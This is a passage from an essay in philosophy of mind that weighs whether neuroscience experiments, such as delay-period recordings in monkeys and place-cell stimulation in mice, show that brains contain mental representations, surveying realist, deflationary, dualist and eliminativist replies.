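One of their cases is working memory in monkeys. A monkey looks at a spot in the centre of a screen while a cue flashes briefly somewhere else. After a delay, usually 1 to 40 seconds, the spot disappears, and the monkey gets a reward for looking where the cue was. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep firing throughout the delay, each only for cues in certain places. Nothing on the screen marks the right place during the delay, so the neurons cannot be responding to a visible cue.

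The neurons might, however, be preparing the eye movement rather than storing the cue's position. Experimenters separated these possibilities by training monkeys to look away from the cue's position on some trials. In 59% of the neurons, activity during the delay depended on where the cue had been, and in 25% it depended on where the monkey was going to look. In another experiment, brighter cues produced stronger activity during the delay, although the eye movements were the same.

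Experimenters also damaged part of the prefrontal cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys then had trouble looking at remembered places on the opposite side of the visual field. They could still look at a cue that stayed on the screen, so the damage had not simply impaired their eye movements. However, the damage removed both kinds of neuron, and a monkey could do the basic task by remembering a planned movement instead of the cue. The evidence that the monkeys used the neurons that indicated the cue is therefore weaker than the evidence that those neurons carried the information.

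If further experiments closed this gap, the tester would have to believe, on Thomson and Piccinini's view, that the monkey's brain contains a representation of the cue's position and that this representation is as real as the action potentials that make it up. She would also have to believe that its content is real, because on their view what a representation does depends on what it is about.

### What the electrode picks up

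Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that this uses "observe" in two ways. In a strict sense, we observe something only if we don't have to infer it from other things using a theory. Someone who sees puddles and concludes that it rained has not observed rain. Drayson allows that an electrode next to a single neuron might let us observe neural activity in something like this sense. But not all neural activity is representational, so the experimenter has to check the activity against criteria that amount to a theory of what representations are.

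In a looser sense, we observe whatever we can infer from observations and a good theory. Neuroscientists may well have observed representations in that sense, but this doesn't change the debate, because its participants already agreed that we should believe in representations if the best theories of the mind include them. Drayson notes that Piccinini describes himself as a scientific realist, someone who believes in the entities of well-supported theories whether or not anyone can observe them.

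Recording an action potential depends on theory too, including Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, but both sides in a dispute about representations accept that law. They disagree about the theory that classifies activity during a delay as a representation. A sceptic can accept every measurement from the monkeys and still deny that carrying information and guiding behaviour are enough for representation.

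Thomson and Piccinini's own treatment of muscles supports Drayson. Their criteria for a motor representation are that a signal correlates with a future state of the body or surroundings, that similar signals correspond to similar future states, and that the signals cause the movements that bring those states about. Electrical activity in a muscle seems to meet all three, yet they deny that it represents movement. They reserve the term "motor representation" for commands that the nervous system generates in pursuit of a goal. This restriction may be sensible, but an experimenter could not derive it from her recordings.

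They also describe one step as an inference themselves. Suppose the cue can appear in any of eight places and the monkey always looks at the right one. Its choice then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the cue. If the cue can affect the choice only by way of some state of the animal during the delay, then

*I*(cue; state) ≥ *I*(cue; choice) = 3 bits.

So some state of the animal must have carried the information, and Thomson and Piccinini say we can infer from this that working memory is representational. But a person who kept a finger pointed at the right place throughout the delay would also satisfy the inequality. The inequality establishes that the information was somewhere in the animal, and we need the theory to infer a representation from that.

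For Drayson, a positive result commits the tester to believing in neural activity with certain causes and effects. It is also evidence for theories that include representations, but whether the tester should believe in representations depends on how well those theories do overall.

### If you can spray them

Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that their best reason for this belief is their ability to use electrons to affect other things, for example by spraying them onto a niobium ball to change its charge. "If you can spray them," he wrote, "they are real." On his view, physicists can believe in electrons for this reason without believing any particular theory of what they are.

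Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, applies this principle to the mind. Unlike Thomson and Piccinini, he regards representations as unobservable. He says we have good reason to believe in one if two conditions hold:

- Changes in the state directly influence observable behaviour.
- We cannot straightforwardly explain the changes in behaviour by non-representational processing of the sensory input.

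The second condition excludes young sunflowers, which turn to follow the sun. A well-understood mechanism explains how light makes them turn, so we don't need to assume that they represent where the sun is.

For people, Nanay relies on an experiment with two brands of matches widely sold in Britain. A Swan Vestas box is 25% larger than a Scottish Bluebell box. The experimenters made an enlarged copy of the Bluebell box and a reduced copy of the Vestas box, and measured how far people opened their hands when reaching for each one.

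| Size of box | Design on the box | Grip |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Swan Vestas (usual size) | Wider |
| Large | Scottish Bluebell (enlarged) | Narrower |
| Small | Swan Vestas (reduced) | Wider |
| Small | Scottish Bluebell (usual size) | Narrower |

People gripped boxes of the same size differently depending on the brand. Nanay concludes that their brains combined what they saw with stored information about the usual size of each box to form a representation of size, which guided the hand. He concedes that a determined critic might explain the difference as a learned response to the colours on the box.

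He therefore adds an everyday example that he considers harder to explain away. You look at a cup, close your eyes and count to ten. A friend tells you that she has moved the cup 10 centimetres to the left, and you reach for it fairly accurately. To do this, you had to combine a record of where the cup was relative to your body with verbal information, and Nanay sees no way to explain that without a representation. The example is more a challenge to his opponents than a test result, and its strength depends on whether they can offer another explanation.

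If Nanay is right, a positive result commits the tester to believing that the person has a state that represents the object's size or position and guides the hand. She can remain undecided about what gives the state its content. The result is also not evidence about other kinds of representation, and Nanay says his argument is compatible with there being no beliefs or desires.

### What the experimenters changed

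Drayson objects that nobody in these examples did anything to a representation. The experimenters changed the boxes, and the friend moved the cup. We infer a change in representation because it would explain the change in behaviour. A physicist who altered something else and then inferred that electrons were involved would not have sprayed electrons in Hacking's sense.

Some of Thomson and Piccinini's examples avoid this objection. When experimenters passed a current through columns of motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, they changed the brain directly, and the monkeys' judgements shifted in the predicted direction. Drayson accepts that such experiments may give us Hacking's kind of reason to believe in the neural properties they change, but someone who rejects representations can believe in those properties too.

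Drayson borrows a distinction between properties that instruments can detect and those that we attribute only because of a theoretical model. Firing rates belong to the first group and content to the second. No instrument measures what a firing rate is about, and experimenters need a theory of content to say that they have changed the content. Drayson adds that we also need a theory to decide when two different firing patterns are instances of the same representation.

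This seems right, but the stimulation experiments are still relevant. They rule out accounts on which the neurons' information about motion played no part in the monkeys' judgements, but not the view that the neurons carry and pass on this information without representing anything, because that view predicts the same shift in their judgements.

### Inference without observation

Representations need not be doubtful just because they are inferred. Aizawa points out that scientists rely on inferences of this kind in work that nobody regards as speculative. His main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning research on how nerve cells produce action potentials. In one experiment, published in 1952, they replaced the sodium in the seawater around a squid's nerve fibre with choline. The current that normally flows into the fibre at the start of an action potential disappeared,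 and a small outward current took its place. They concluded that sodium ions carry the inward current. They had not seen any ions cross the membrane, but their hypothesis explained why the current changed.

Aizawa suggests that we infer even a neuron's firing rate from what appears on a measuring device. If so, Thomson and Piccinini may be right that representations and action potentials have the same status, but only because scientists infer both.

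Aizawa calls this reasoning "abduction" and distinguishes it from inference to the best explanation. A theory of inference to the best explanation needs a rule for choosing between rival hypotheses that would each explain the evidence, and abduction includes no such rule. In the basic memory task, for example, "the neurons preserve the position of the cue" and "the neurons prepare the eye movement" both explain the activity during the delay. Experimenters could choose between them only after designing a task in which the hypotheses made different predictions.

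An inference to a representation is also stronger if scientists did not devise the hypothesis solely to fit the behaviour, as Skinner complained they do. Aizawa points to cases where recordings from single cells agree with an earlier inference from behaviour. Tolman had inferred cognitive maps from rats' behaviour by 1948, and John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky first reported what we now call place cells in 1971. Tolman could not have adjusted his hypothesis to fit cells that nobody had found, so the agreement is stronger evidence than another maze experiment would be.

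Aizawa admits that philosophers have hardly begun to explain how such findings support each other, or the limits on inferring representations from behaviour. On his account, a positive result gives the tester a reason to believe in the representation that would explain it. How firmly she should believe in it depends on which rival explanations she has ruled out.

### Content as a gloss

A tester might accept all of this reasoning about the internal state and still doubt that she has discovered its content. Egan takes this view in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. She holds that the vehicle, the physical state that has the causal effects, is as real as anything else in a well-confirmed science, but that the content is a gloss the researcher adds to explain what the state is doing.

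She illustrates the distinction with a device that adds. Its physical states *p*₁ and *p*₂ cause it to enter a third state, *p*₃. One mapping groups physical states into types by their causal roles, and a second assigns a number to each type. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ stand for 2 and 3, the device works as an adder only if *p*₃ stands for 5.

The causes inside the device do not fully determine the second mapping. If we doubled every number, the same three states would stand for 4, 6 and 10. The device would still be adding, since 2*n* + 2*m* = 2(*n* + *m*), and nothing inside it would have changed. Someone using it to count pairs of shoes might prefer the original numbers, while someone counting single shoes might prefer the doubled ones.

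Egan thinks some facts about a computation are not a matter of choice. Her "theory proper" includes the mathematical function the system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the facts about which conditions in the surroundings normally go along with which internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain why an animal succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. The gloss then connects the theory with the ability we wanted to explain, such as seeing or reaching. It also helps researchers keep track of what is happening in the system, and it can stand in for parts of a theory they haven't worked out yet.

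The facts limit which gloss is appropriate. We could not interpret a brain state as representing share prices unless it tracked them. Within these limits, the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For a frog that snaps at a passing fly, Egan would choose the content "fly" to explain how the frog lives in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its visual system works. The state might equally represent an undetached part of a fly, but she says we prefer "fly" because our language divides up the world that way.

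The philosopher William Bechtel has objected that neuroscientists do not work this way. Researchers who study place cells and related cells are trying to find out what the cells represent, and their early answers led to further discoveries. Egan replies that the real achievement was finding out which conditions make the cells fire and how their firing controls behaviour. She thinks that calling a cell's firing a representation of a place is convenient and can guide research, but adds nothing of theoretical significance.

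Egan's reply works well for the experiment in which Robinson and colleagues activated start-zone cells in mice, which then ran past the reward zone. We can say that the mice misrepresented where they were. We can also say that cells which normally fire near the start fired farther along the track, and that later processes responded as they normally would near the start. The second description explains the overshooting without mentioning content. But it does mention what is normal, so Egan still needs a standard for when the cells are firing as they should if she wants to call the result a failure.

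On Egan's view, a tester who gets a positive result in the monkey experiment must accept that the monkey has a state that depends on where the cue was and helps control where the monkey looks. When the tester adds that this state represents the cue's position, she is describing the same facts in a way that suits her purposes.

### The researcher's aims

Neander objects to views of this kind, though she does not claim to reproduce Egan's view exactly. A researcher who aims to explain how frogs see is in a mental state about frogs' vision and not, say, about how geese fly, so her aim has content. If the content of the frog's state depends on the researcher's aim, what does the content of that aim depend on? If it depends on somebody else's aims, the same question arises about those. If nothing explains why the aim has its content, the pragmatist has accepted meaning as a basic feature of the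 world, as dualists do.

A pragmatist can answer that her account covers only the internal states that cognitive scientists describe, and that the thoughts of whole people get their content in some other way. In the discussion of her own essay, Neander takes this to be Egan's position and replies that the pragmatist must still explain how those thoughts get their content.

This is a fair demand, but it does not refute the narrower view. We can explain why a map shows rivers in blue by mentioning what the mapmaker wanted, even without a theory of wanting. However, the narrower view creates a problem for the many philosophers who hoped to explain people's thoughts by the representations in their brains. If the content of brain states depends on what researchers think, it cannot also give researchers' thoughts their content.

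Neander also doubts that researchers' different aims produce competing contents. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what a toad hunts, but the toad doesn't need that concept. Someone studying how the toad recognises things may say its state represents something worm-like, while someone studying how it turns towards them may say the state represents a position. These descriptions fit together as "something worm-like over there", and the toad could be right about one part and wrong about the other.

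Neander argues that even if two good methods always led us to assign incompatible contents to a state, we could say that the state has one content relative to the first method and another relative to the second. Something about the state would still explain why each content suited its method. This is a strong point against treating content as unreal merely because it varies with our interests. On Neander's naturalist view, a tester who gets a positive result must accept that some facts give the state its content, even if nobody has yet identified them.

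### Simplifying the brain

Neander mentions another defence that Egan has proposed, which is that ascribing content is a form of idealisation. Scientists often idealise by describing something as simpler than it is, for example when they ignore friction to calculate how a ball rolls down a slope. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the brain is too complex and changeable for anyone to describe in full, so neuroscientists have to leave most of it out. One way to do so is to describe neurons as representing things, which lets a researcher relate a neuron's firing directly to an object in the world and ignore most of what happens in between.

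Research on the primary motor cortex, which helps control movement, shows why this might matter. In a classic experiment that Thomson and Piccinini describe, monkeys moved one hand in any of eight directions, and individual neurons fired most before movements in a particular direction. The neurons seemed to represent direction, but other researchers have since argued that such neurons are better described as indicating speed, force, muscle activity, or goals such as grasping a small object. The same neuron can also behave differently when the task or the monkey's posture changes.

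Thomson and Piccinini conclude that populations of these neurons appear to represent all of these things, in ways that change with the situation. If Chirimuuta is right, each description may instead be a simplification that works for a certain kind of experiment. For example, allowing only eight hand movements removes much of the variation that would make "direction" a poor description.

A simplified description can still be true of something. A road map leaves out nearly everything about a city, but the streets it shows exist. Researchers have better reason to treat a representational description as more than a convenience when it also predicts behaviour, and the effects of interventions, in tasks unlike the one in which they first found it. On Chirimuuta's view, a positive result commits the tester to believing that the description works for these purposes and under these conditions, but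 not that the brain contains a state with that content independently of anyone's attempt to understand it.

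## Why do dualists say the tests miss meaning?

Dualists about content say that the tests can find only physical facts, and that whether a state is about something is a further fact. A dualist can accept every experimental result described so far, including that place cells fire in particular places, that a mouse's brain uses this information, and that activating the cells at the wrong moment makes the mouse run past its reward. But she denies that these facts make the firing about a place.

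Plantinga argues in *Against Materialism* that if materialism is true, the belief that the British lost the American Revolutionary War must be something like an event in the nervous system. But he thinks no material process could be about the British, or about anything else.

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". A road sign has derived intentionality, because it is about a town only because people use it that way. A driver's thought about the town has original intentionality if it does not get its aboutness from people in this way. As Neander notes, dualists think that nothing explains original intentionality, because the thought simply is about the town. Basic laws of nature may still link thoughts with particular contents to particular brain states.

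Naturalists have not agreed on what the toad's cells represent, which gives dualists some encouragement. But the problem may still have a solution, so dualists also argue that no physical account could succeed.

### From Brentano to Chisholm

The modern debate goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 looked for a feature that all mental phenomena share. He settled on what medieval philosophers had called "intentional inexistence", meaning that an object exists in the mental act. For example, a person who judges must affirm or deny something, and a person who loves must love something. Brentano wrote that "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

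Brentano's examples of physical phenomena included a colour, a chord that someone hears, and warmth. His distinction between mental and physical phenomena sounds like dualism, but it contrasts hearing with the sound, not with the activity of neurons. *Brentano's Thesis* (1996) argues that he never held that materialism was false or that mental events were irreducible to physical ones. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) takes his thesis to imply that no physical science can absorb or replace psychology. These readings are compatible, since a science may need its own concepts even if everything it studies is physical.

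In *Intentional Inexistence*, a chapter published in 1957, Roderick Chisholm restated the thesis as a claim about sentences, and later philosophers argued about it in that form. He claimed that we need what he called intentional sentences to describe believing, wanting or hoping, but never to describe anything non-psychological. One mark of such a sentence is that it leaves open whether its object exists. "The rat is next to the food" is false if there is no food, while "the rat is looking for food" can be true whether or not there is any.

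If Chisholm is right, a researcher could describe every firing rate in a rat's brain without using an intentional sentence, and "this state represents food on the left" would not follow from her description. However, this would not show that the two kinds of sentence describe different kinds of fact. Nobody can define "chair" in the language of particle physics, yet chairs are made only of particles. An eliminativist can also accept Chisholm's point and conclude that science should do without intentional sentences. A dualist therefore needs a further argument that the fact missing from the researcher's description is real and non-physical.

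### Addition and quaddition

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that some human thinking is too definite to be a physical process:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When a person adds, she performs addition and not any function incompatible with it.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way, because whatever it does fits several incompatible functions equally well.
3. Therefore, some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

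To support the second premise, Ross uses "quus", or quaddition, a function that the philosopher Saul Kripke invented in 1982. It gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 56 and 57 | 113 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose a calculator has only ever received numbers below 57. Its answers fit both functions, so they don't show which one it computes. We could find out by entering 68 and 57, but Ross then moves the dividing line above every number the calculator accepts. If it accepts up to eight digits, for example, the alternative function could give the sum when both numbers are below 100 million and 5 otherwise. Testing all 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ pairs at a billion pairs a second would take 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, and we wouldn't find any pair for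 which this function and addition differ. Even an endless series of answers might not be enough, since two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones.

Ross concludes that the calculator only simulates addition. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. He would presumably say the same of the language model that seemed to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence.

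Ross thinks people do more than simulate addition. A person who adds is doing something that would give the right sum for any numbers, even if she would tire or make a mistake before reaching the answer. Ross argues that denying this is self-defeating, because anyone who says people only simulate addition has to define addition to say so, and defining a function is already a determinate thought. He adds that the denial would also rule out logical reasoning. An argument is valid only if its form guarantees a true conclusion from true premises in every possible case, so a person who reasons validly must be using that exact form.

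A naturalist can object to the second premise on the grounds that a calculator's outputs are not the only physical facts about it. Suppose it adds column by column. For 68 + 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, giving 125. A machine that computed Kripke's function would need an extra mechanism to detect numbers of 57 or more. If we open the calculator and find no such mechanism, we have good evidence that it doesn't compute that function.

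Inspecting the mechanism doesn't rule out a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for the machine. The naturalist can appeal to what the mechanism is for. A designer chose the calculator's mechanism, or learning favoured the one in a person's brain, because treating every column alike gave correct sums, and an exception for nine-digit numbers never contributed to that success.

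Ross insists that no description of the mechanism, however detailed, would help. But his examples mainly show that a list of outputs is compatible with many mathematical functions, which is a point about evidence. He needs the stronger claim that nothing physical settles which one is being computed, and the appeal to a mechanism's function makes this doubtful. It is still open to dispute whether a mechanism's function could fix the right answer for numbers that no brain or calculator will ever process.

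The first premise is questionable too. *Purity of Form and Function* (2013), a guest blog post, replies to Ross that people don't think in "pure forms". Kripke had used quaddition to raise the same doubt about people. A woman who had always meant quaddition by "plus" would be just as certain that she was "adding". Our certainty therefore can't show that we mean addition, and the determinacy Ross finds in his thinking may be an illusion.

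Ross could answer that we could not have explained how the two functions differ without thinking determinately. But we explained it with a short definition and a four-row table, which are as open to deviant readings as the calculator's outputs. If they were determinate enough for a reader to follow, it is unclear why a physical process could not be determinate enough to count as adding. The argument still has defenders. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013), for example, answers objections from several critics.

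Even if Ross is right, his argument does not apply to most of the animal experiments. It concerns human understanding, which he allows may have a physical medium, and he treats a neurobiological explanation of animal cognition as a modest project. In the chapter version of *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, he adds a parallel argument that judgements have more definite content than any physical process could have. This second argument is closer to what the tests are about, but it also assumes that physical facts can't exclude the rival interpretations.

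### Knowing what one is thinking about

Laurence BonJour's argument starts from self-knowledge. A person who is thinking about dogs knows that she is thinking about dogs and not cats, and she doesn't have to find this out by studying her past encounters with dogs. BonJour, in *What Is It Like to Be a Human (Instead of a Bat)?*, imagines a Martian scientist who knows every physical fact about BonJour's brain while he is thinking about dogs. The Martian has the concept of a dog too. BonJour argues that the Martian still could not tell, from the brain alone, that the thought was about dogs and not about radishes, typewriters or free will. We can set out the argument as follows:

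1. A person who consciously thinks about something normally knows what it is, without investigating her relations to the outside world.
2. If materialism is true, she has direct access only to physical states inside her.
3. So if materialism is true, those states must be enough to fix what she is thinking about, at least as far as she grasps it.
4. But someone who knew every physical fact about those states could not work out from them what she is thinking about.
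5. So the physical facts leave out a fact about her thought, and materialism is false.

A brain decoder that outputs "dog" relies on facts from outside the brain, because its training labels came from what people were looking at or said they were thinking about. BonJour's Martian has to deduce the content from a description of the neurons alone, so the decoder is not a counterexample to BonJour's argument.

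BonJour argues that knowing how the person's internal states relate to one another would not be enough. Different sets of concepts could have the same pattern of relations, and a system could have the right pattern by accident while representing nothing. He accepts that outside facts settle part of what a thought is about. People thought about water before anyone knew its chemical composition, and in a sense they were thinking about H₂O. But they also had something consciously in mind, such as a clear liquid that people drink, and he wants the materialist to explain that content.

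In a chapter of *The Waning of Materialism* (Koons and Bealer, 2010), BonJour applies the argument to Jerry Fodor's theory that we think in an inner language. On this theory, a person thinks about the Middle East by having a certain symbol in the right place in her brain. Like the word "dog", the symbol could have stood for anything, and it stands for the Middle East only because of its causal relations. She has no access to those relations while thinking, so BonJour asks how she can know what the symbol stands for.

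One reply is that she uses the same symbol again when she thinks about her own thought. Her belief that she is thinking about the Middle East is then bound to be correct, whatever gave the symbol its meaning. BonJour objects that this isn't enough for understanding. A lost hiker who says "I am here" is bound to be correct too, but she doesn't know where she is.

A materialist can answer that someone who thinks about dogs, unlike the hiker with her symbol, can also recognise dogs, imagine them and predict that they will bark. The materialist can add that the sense that understanding involves anything more may be an illusion. BonJour replies that this would appeal only to someone already convinced of materialism. But these abilities do account for much of what we ordinarily call knowing what one is thinking about, and researchers can test for them. Anything left over seems to be the conscious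 experience of understanding, so the dualist's argument is only as strong as the case that physical facts can't explain consciousness.

Materialists can also deny that the Martian must be able to deduce the content. The same fact may be described in terms of neurons or in terms of thoughts, even if neither description can be deduced from the other. BonJour answers that the state would then have two aspects, and that the Martian would still not know about one of them. His opponents can say that the state has only one aspect, which people know in two ways. This disagreement is about what materialism has to explain, and further recordings would not resolve it.

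BonJour does not claim that dualism does better. In his chapter in Koons and Bealer, he admits that he has no clear account of how a thought's intrinsic character could make it about dogs, and says that an immaterial substance would not obviously help explain it. This fits Horowitz's view in *Plantinga on Materialism and Intentionality* that intentionality is neutral between materialism and dualism. Horowitz sees no reason why interactions among physical things could not determine what a state is about.

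### Content that depends on experience

Some philosophers agree with BonJour that content depends on consciousness but do not reject materialism. Strawson, who counts himself a materialist, argues in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* that nothing can have intentionality without having experience. Brian Loar argues in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* that we find an internal kind of intentionality when we attend to what experience is like.

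The view that content depends on experience leads to dualism only if nothing physical can explain experience. If experience is a brain process, then content that depends on it also depends on the brain, and a reliable physical test for experience would be part of a test for content.

On this view, the existing tests are incomplete because they don't test for experience. Even if an experimenter shows that a toad's brain carries and uses information about worm-like movement, she has not shown that it represents anything unless she also has reason to think the toad has experiences. Similarly, when researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a language model's activations, the model answered in French terms, but the swap did not test for experience and so could not establish content in this sense.

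The view has difficulty with unconscious processing, such as the step in which vision registers an object's apparent size before correcting for distance. A defender can say that this step has no content, or that it has content only because of its connection with conscious vision. If she says it has no content, she has to explain in some other way how the visual system could get the size wrong at that stage.

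### Symbols and their users

A related objection does not depend on consciousness. Horst (1996) argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that a symbol has meaning only because of the conventions and intentions of the people who use it. For example, the letters d, o and g refer to dogs because English speakers use them that way. Even whether a curved line counts as the letter p depends on conventions about letters.

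This causes trouble for Fodor's theory. If a thought gets its content from an inner symbol, and the symbol gets its meaning from people's intentions, then the theory explains one mental state by appealing to others. Those would need symbols of their own, so the explanation never ends. John Searle had made a similar objection about symbols in computers, but Horst thinks the problem lies in the notion of a symbol and has little to do with computers.

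Neither philosopher needs dualism to make this point. They deny only that symbols can be the original source of meaning, so the source could still be physical. Searle holds that the biology of the brain produces intentionality.

Fodor answered that the inner code is not conventional and only resembles a public language. Horst replies that we then can't assume inner symbols have meaning in the way words do, so their meaning needs a separate explanation. Theories that base content on biological function or structure try to provide one. Horst doubts that a causal definition of "meaning" for inner symbols could explain the intentionality of thought, but his point about conventions does not rule out such theories, because the function of a toad's cells does not depend on anyone's conventions.

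Horst's objection is a useful warning about labels. When a researcher finds a direction in a network's activations and calls it "Spanish", the word has its meaning because people speak English, and naming the direction doesn't explain how the network's state could be about a language. Horst accepts that psychologists may call internal states representations by analogy, as long as they don't rely on the word's ordinary meaning to explain intentionality.

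### Chapman's dilemma

David Chapman, who worked on AI in the 1980s, thinks that materialists who replaced the soul with mental representations still rely on the kind of non-physical thing they hoped to remove. In *A billion tiny spooks*, an unfinished draft on his website Meaningness, he considers the theory that beliefs are sentences in an inner language, implemented by physical states of the brain. These sentences are supposed to be about things outside the head. Chapman argues that nothing physical in the head could have such a connection with the outside world, so the representations would have to be non-physical, which is why he calls them spooks.

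So physicalism, the representational theory, or both must be false. A dualist would reject physicalism. Chapman considers dualism almost certainly wrong and rejects the representational theory instead, though he has no strong opinion about physicalism in general.

The argument depends on the claim that physical states can't be about distant things. The draft says there are good reasons to believe this but doesn't give them. Chapman explains a little more in *Comments on "A billion tiny spooks"* (2015). He has few objections to saying that neurons in the primary visual cortex represent edges, because a direct causal path leads from the edge to the neurons. His main objection concerns knowledge like the fact that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. He has never been there, and his causal connection with the city runs through other people. He can also know facts about a fictional wizard,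 who has no causal connection with anybody. He infers that such knowledge is partly outside the head, spread across the people he relies on.

One reader pointed out that a person shut in a room for two weeks could still name the capital of Burkina Faso. Something in her head must be enough for her to give the answer, but this does not show that it is about the city. Chapman can say that her word "Ouagadougou" refers to the city only because of other people. A naturalist can accept that too, since a causal chain can run through other people and still be physical. Fictional characters are harder for a causal theory to explain, but neither example shows that representations would have to be non-physical.

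Most of the experiments on animal perception meet Chapman's own standard. His doubts apply more to studies of whether a language model represents the truth of a statement about a city, because the model is connected to the city only through what people have written.

### Could a test result count against a dualist?

A dualist might hold that, by a basic law of nature, a mouse has a thought about the reward zone whenever its brain is in a certain state. A naturalist would say that being in this state, given what the state is for, is all there is to having the thought. Both expect the same results from recording, stimulating and silencing the neurons, so those results favour neither view. Horst makes the same point about psychology as a whole, arguing that a good empirical theory could be equally compatible with materialism and with a dualism on which mind and brain run in parallel.

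This dualist can still use experiments to decide which laws to accept. If silencing a brain area leaves a monkey's judgements of motion unchanged, she has less reason to link the content of those judgements to activity there. She could also lose the argument if naturalists found a theory that explained why each state has the content it does. Her basic laws would then be unnecessary, even though they would not contradict any measurement.

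Some dualists hold views that evidence could more easily count against. According to Koons and Bealer, several contributors to their volume call for a search for new causal laws of consciousness. If such laws affect the brain, some neurons should occasionally behave differently from what ordinary physics predicts. BonJour points out that no feasible study could prove that non-physical causes never have small effects on the human body. Still, the hypothesis would become less plausible if more precise measurements also found no such effects.

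A researcher can already make this check in an artificial network by recalculating every activation from the input and the weights, which leaves nothing for a non-physical cause to change. If a basic law gave the network's states content, that content would not affect the output.

A dualist might say that the same is true of people, but BonJour argues that if physical causes completely explain what people say about their thoughts, it is hard to see how their words could be about those thoughts. He therefore expects conscious states to affect behaviour, so a sufficiently detailed study of the brain could test his view.

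Koons and Bealer describe an Aristotelian view that tries to avoid this risk. The particles in a person's body behave just as physics predicts, but the powers at work belong to the whole person, not the particles. Content can then affect behaviour without leaving a trace an experimenter could detect. No test result could count against this view or support it over materialism, so its defenders have to rely entirely on philosophical arguments.

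## Could the results be explained without representations?

Eliminativists about content think the results could be explained without representations. They agree with dualists that no set of facts about neurons amounts to meaning, but conclude that neurons have no meaning that needs explaining. They accept the recordings and the effects of the interventions, and explain both by citing causes that are not about anything.

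### Beliefs and representations

"Eliminativism" is also the name of a more famous view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines as the claim that some or all of the mental states we ordinarily talk about do not exist. Paul Churchland gave its best-known defence in 1981. He argued that talk of beliefs and desires is a folk theory of behaviour, and a poor one because it explains little about dreams, memory or mental illness. He added that folk theories of physics and disease had turned out to be badly wrong. Churchland expected scientists to conclude that beliefs do not exist, as doctors did with demons, rather than keep them under a new description, as physicists kept light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation.

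Churchland did not expect the same of representations. In *Plato's Camera* (2012), he treated the joint activity of *n* neurons as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. He argued that learning shapes this space until distances between points match similarities in the world, much as distances on a map match distances on the ground. On his view, a rat's brain can represent where the food is without the rat believing that the food is on the left. He can therefore accept the experiments on place cells as evidence of representation.

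The more radical eliminativists reject representations as well as beliefs. In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some artificial networks store information so diffusely that no part of them corresponds to any single belief. By 2007, Ramsey had concluded that such networks contain no representations at all.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks what a state must do to serve as a representation. If a biologist says that an organ contains a pump, but the structure only absorbs a chemical, the biologist has actually found a sponge. Ramsey thinks that many neuroscientists have similarly found states that respond to things and cause other things, and have called them representations without saying what representing adds.

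A theory of content does not meet this challenge by itself. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on the Earth's magnetic field, but it functions as a representation because a person uses it to find out which way she is facing. A brain has no such person inside it, and if we added an interpreter, we would have to explain how the interpreter understands anything. Without one, "representation" may mean no more than "state in the middle of a causal chain".

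Ramsey thinks this is what has happened with feature detectors, such as neurons that fire in response to edges or faces. According to *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, Ramsey compares them to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, its movement sets off the shot, and gunmakers include it for that purpose, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. The cells in the toad's brain that fire at worm-like movement seem to have a similar job, since they pass on an effect from the eye to the muscles the toad uses to snap. The fact that the cells evolved to do this doesn't show that they represent anything, because the pin also has a function.

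The pin would pass the basic versions of the tests, too. We could tell from its position whether someone had pulled the trigger, and pushing the pin forward would fire the gun. Thomson and Piccinini's criteria for a sensory representation exclude the pin, since they require a range of signals that corresponds to a range of external states. But a slightly more complicated machine can meet that requirement, as the next example shows.

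Ramsey answers the objection that scientists can use the word "representation" however they like, as long as their theories work. He imagines a doctor with a "representational theory of disease", on which representations cause most illnesses. By "representations" she means viruses and bacteria, so her theory may be excellent, but it is a theory of germs. Ramsey admits that deciding whether a state does something recognisably representational is a judgement call, so a critic with different intuitions may not be persuaded.

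### Maps that can be wrong

Ramsey accepts some internal representations. He thinks a state can meet the challenge if it is part of a map-like model, of the kind Gallistel describes, that the system uses in place of the thing modeled. A rat that navigates with such a model is using a map, even though nobody reads it.

Changing one part of an internal map would affect behavior differently from changing one part of a set of relays. Suppose ten rooms stand in a row, with a door between each room and the next. A rat that starts in one room and looks for food in another can make 10 × 9 = 90 different trips. If the rat has an internal map, and an experimenter alters it to show the door between the fifth and sixth rooms as shut, the rat should stop attempting the 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 trips that go through that door and continue to make the other 40. If it had learned a separate response for each trip,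 a single change would be unlikely to have this effect. The altered map would also be wrong in a clear sense, because it would lead the rat to avoid a door that is actually open.

Tonneau thinks Ramsey's own argument also counts against maps. Driftwood that happens to match the layout of an island is not a map until someone uses it as one, and she can do that because she knows about both. Nothing in the rat's brain compares its neurons with the rooms. A key also works because its notches match the pins of a lock, but we don't say it represents the lock.

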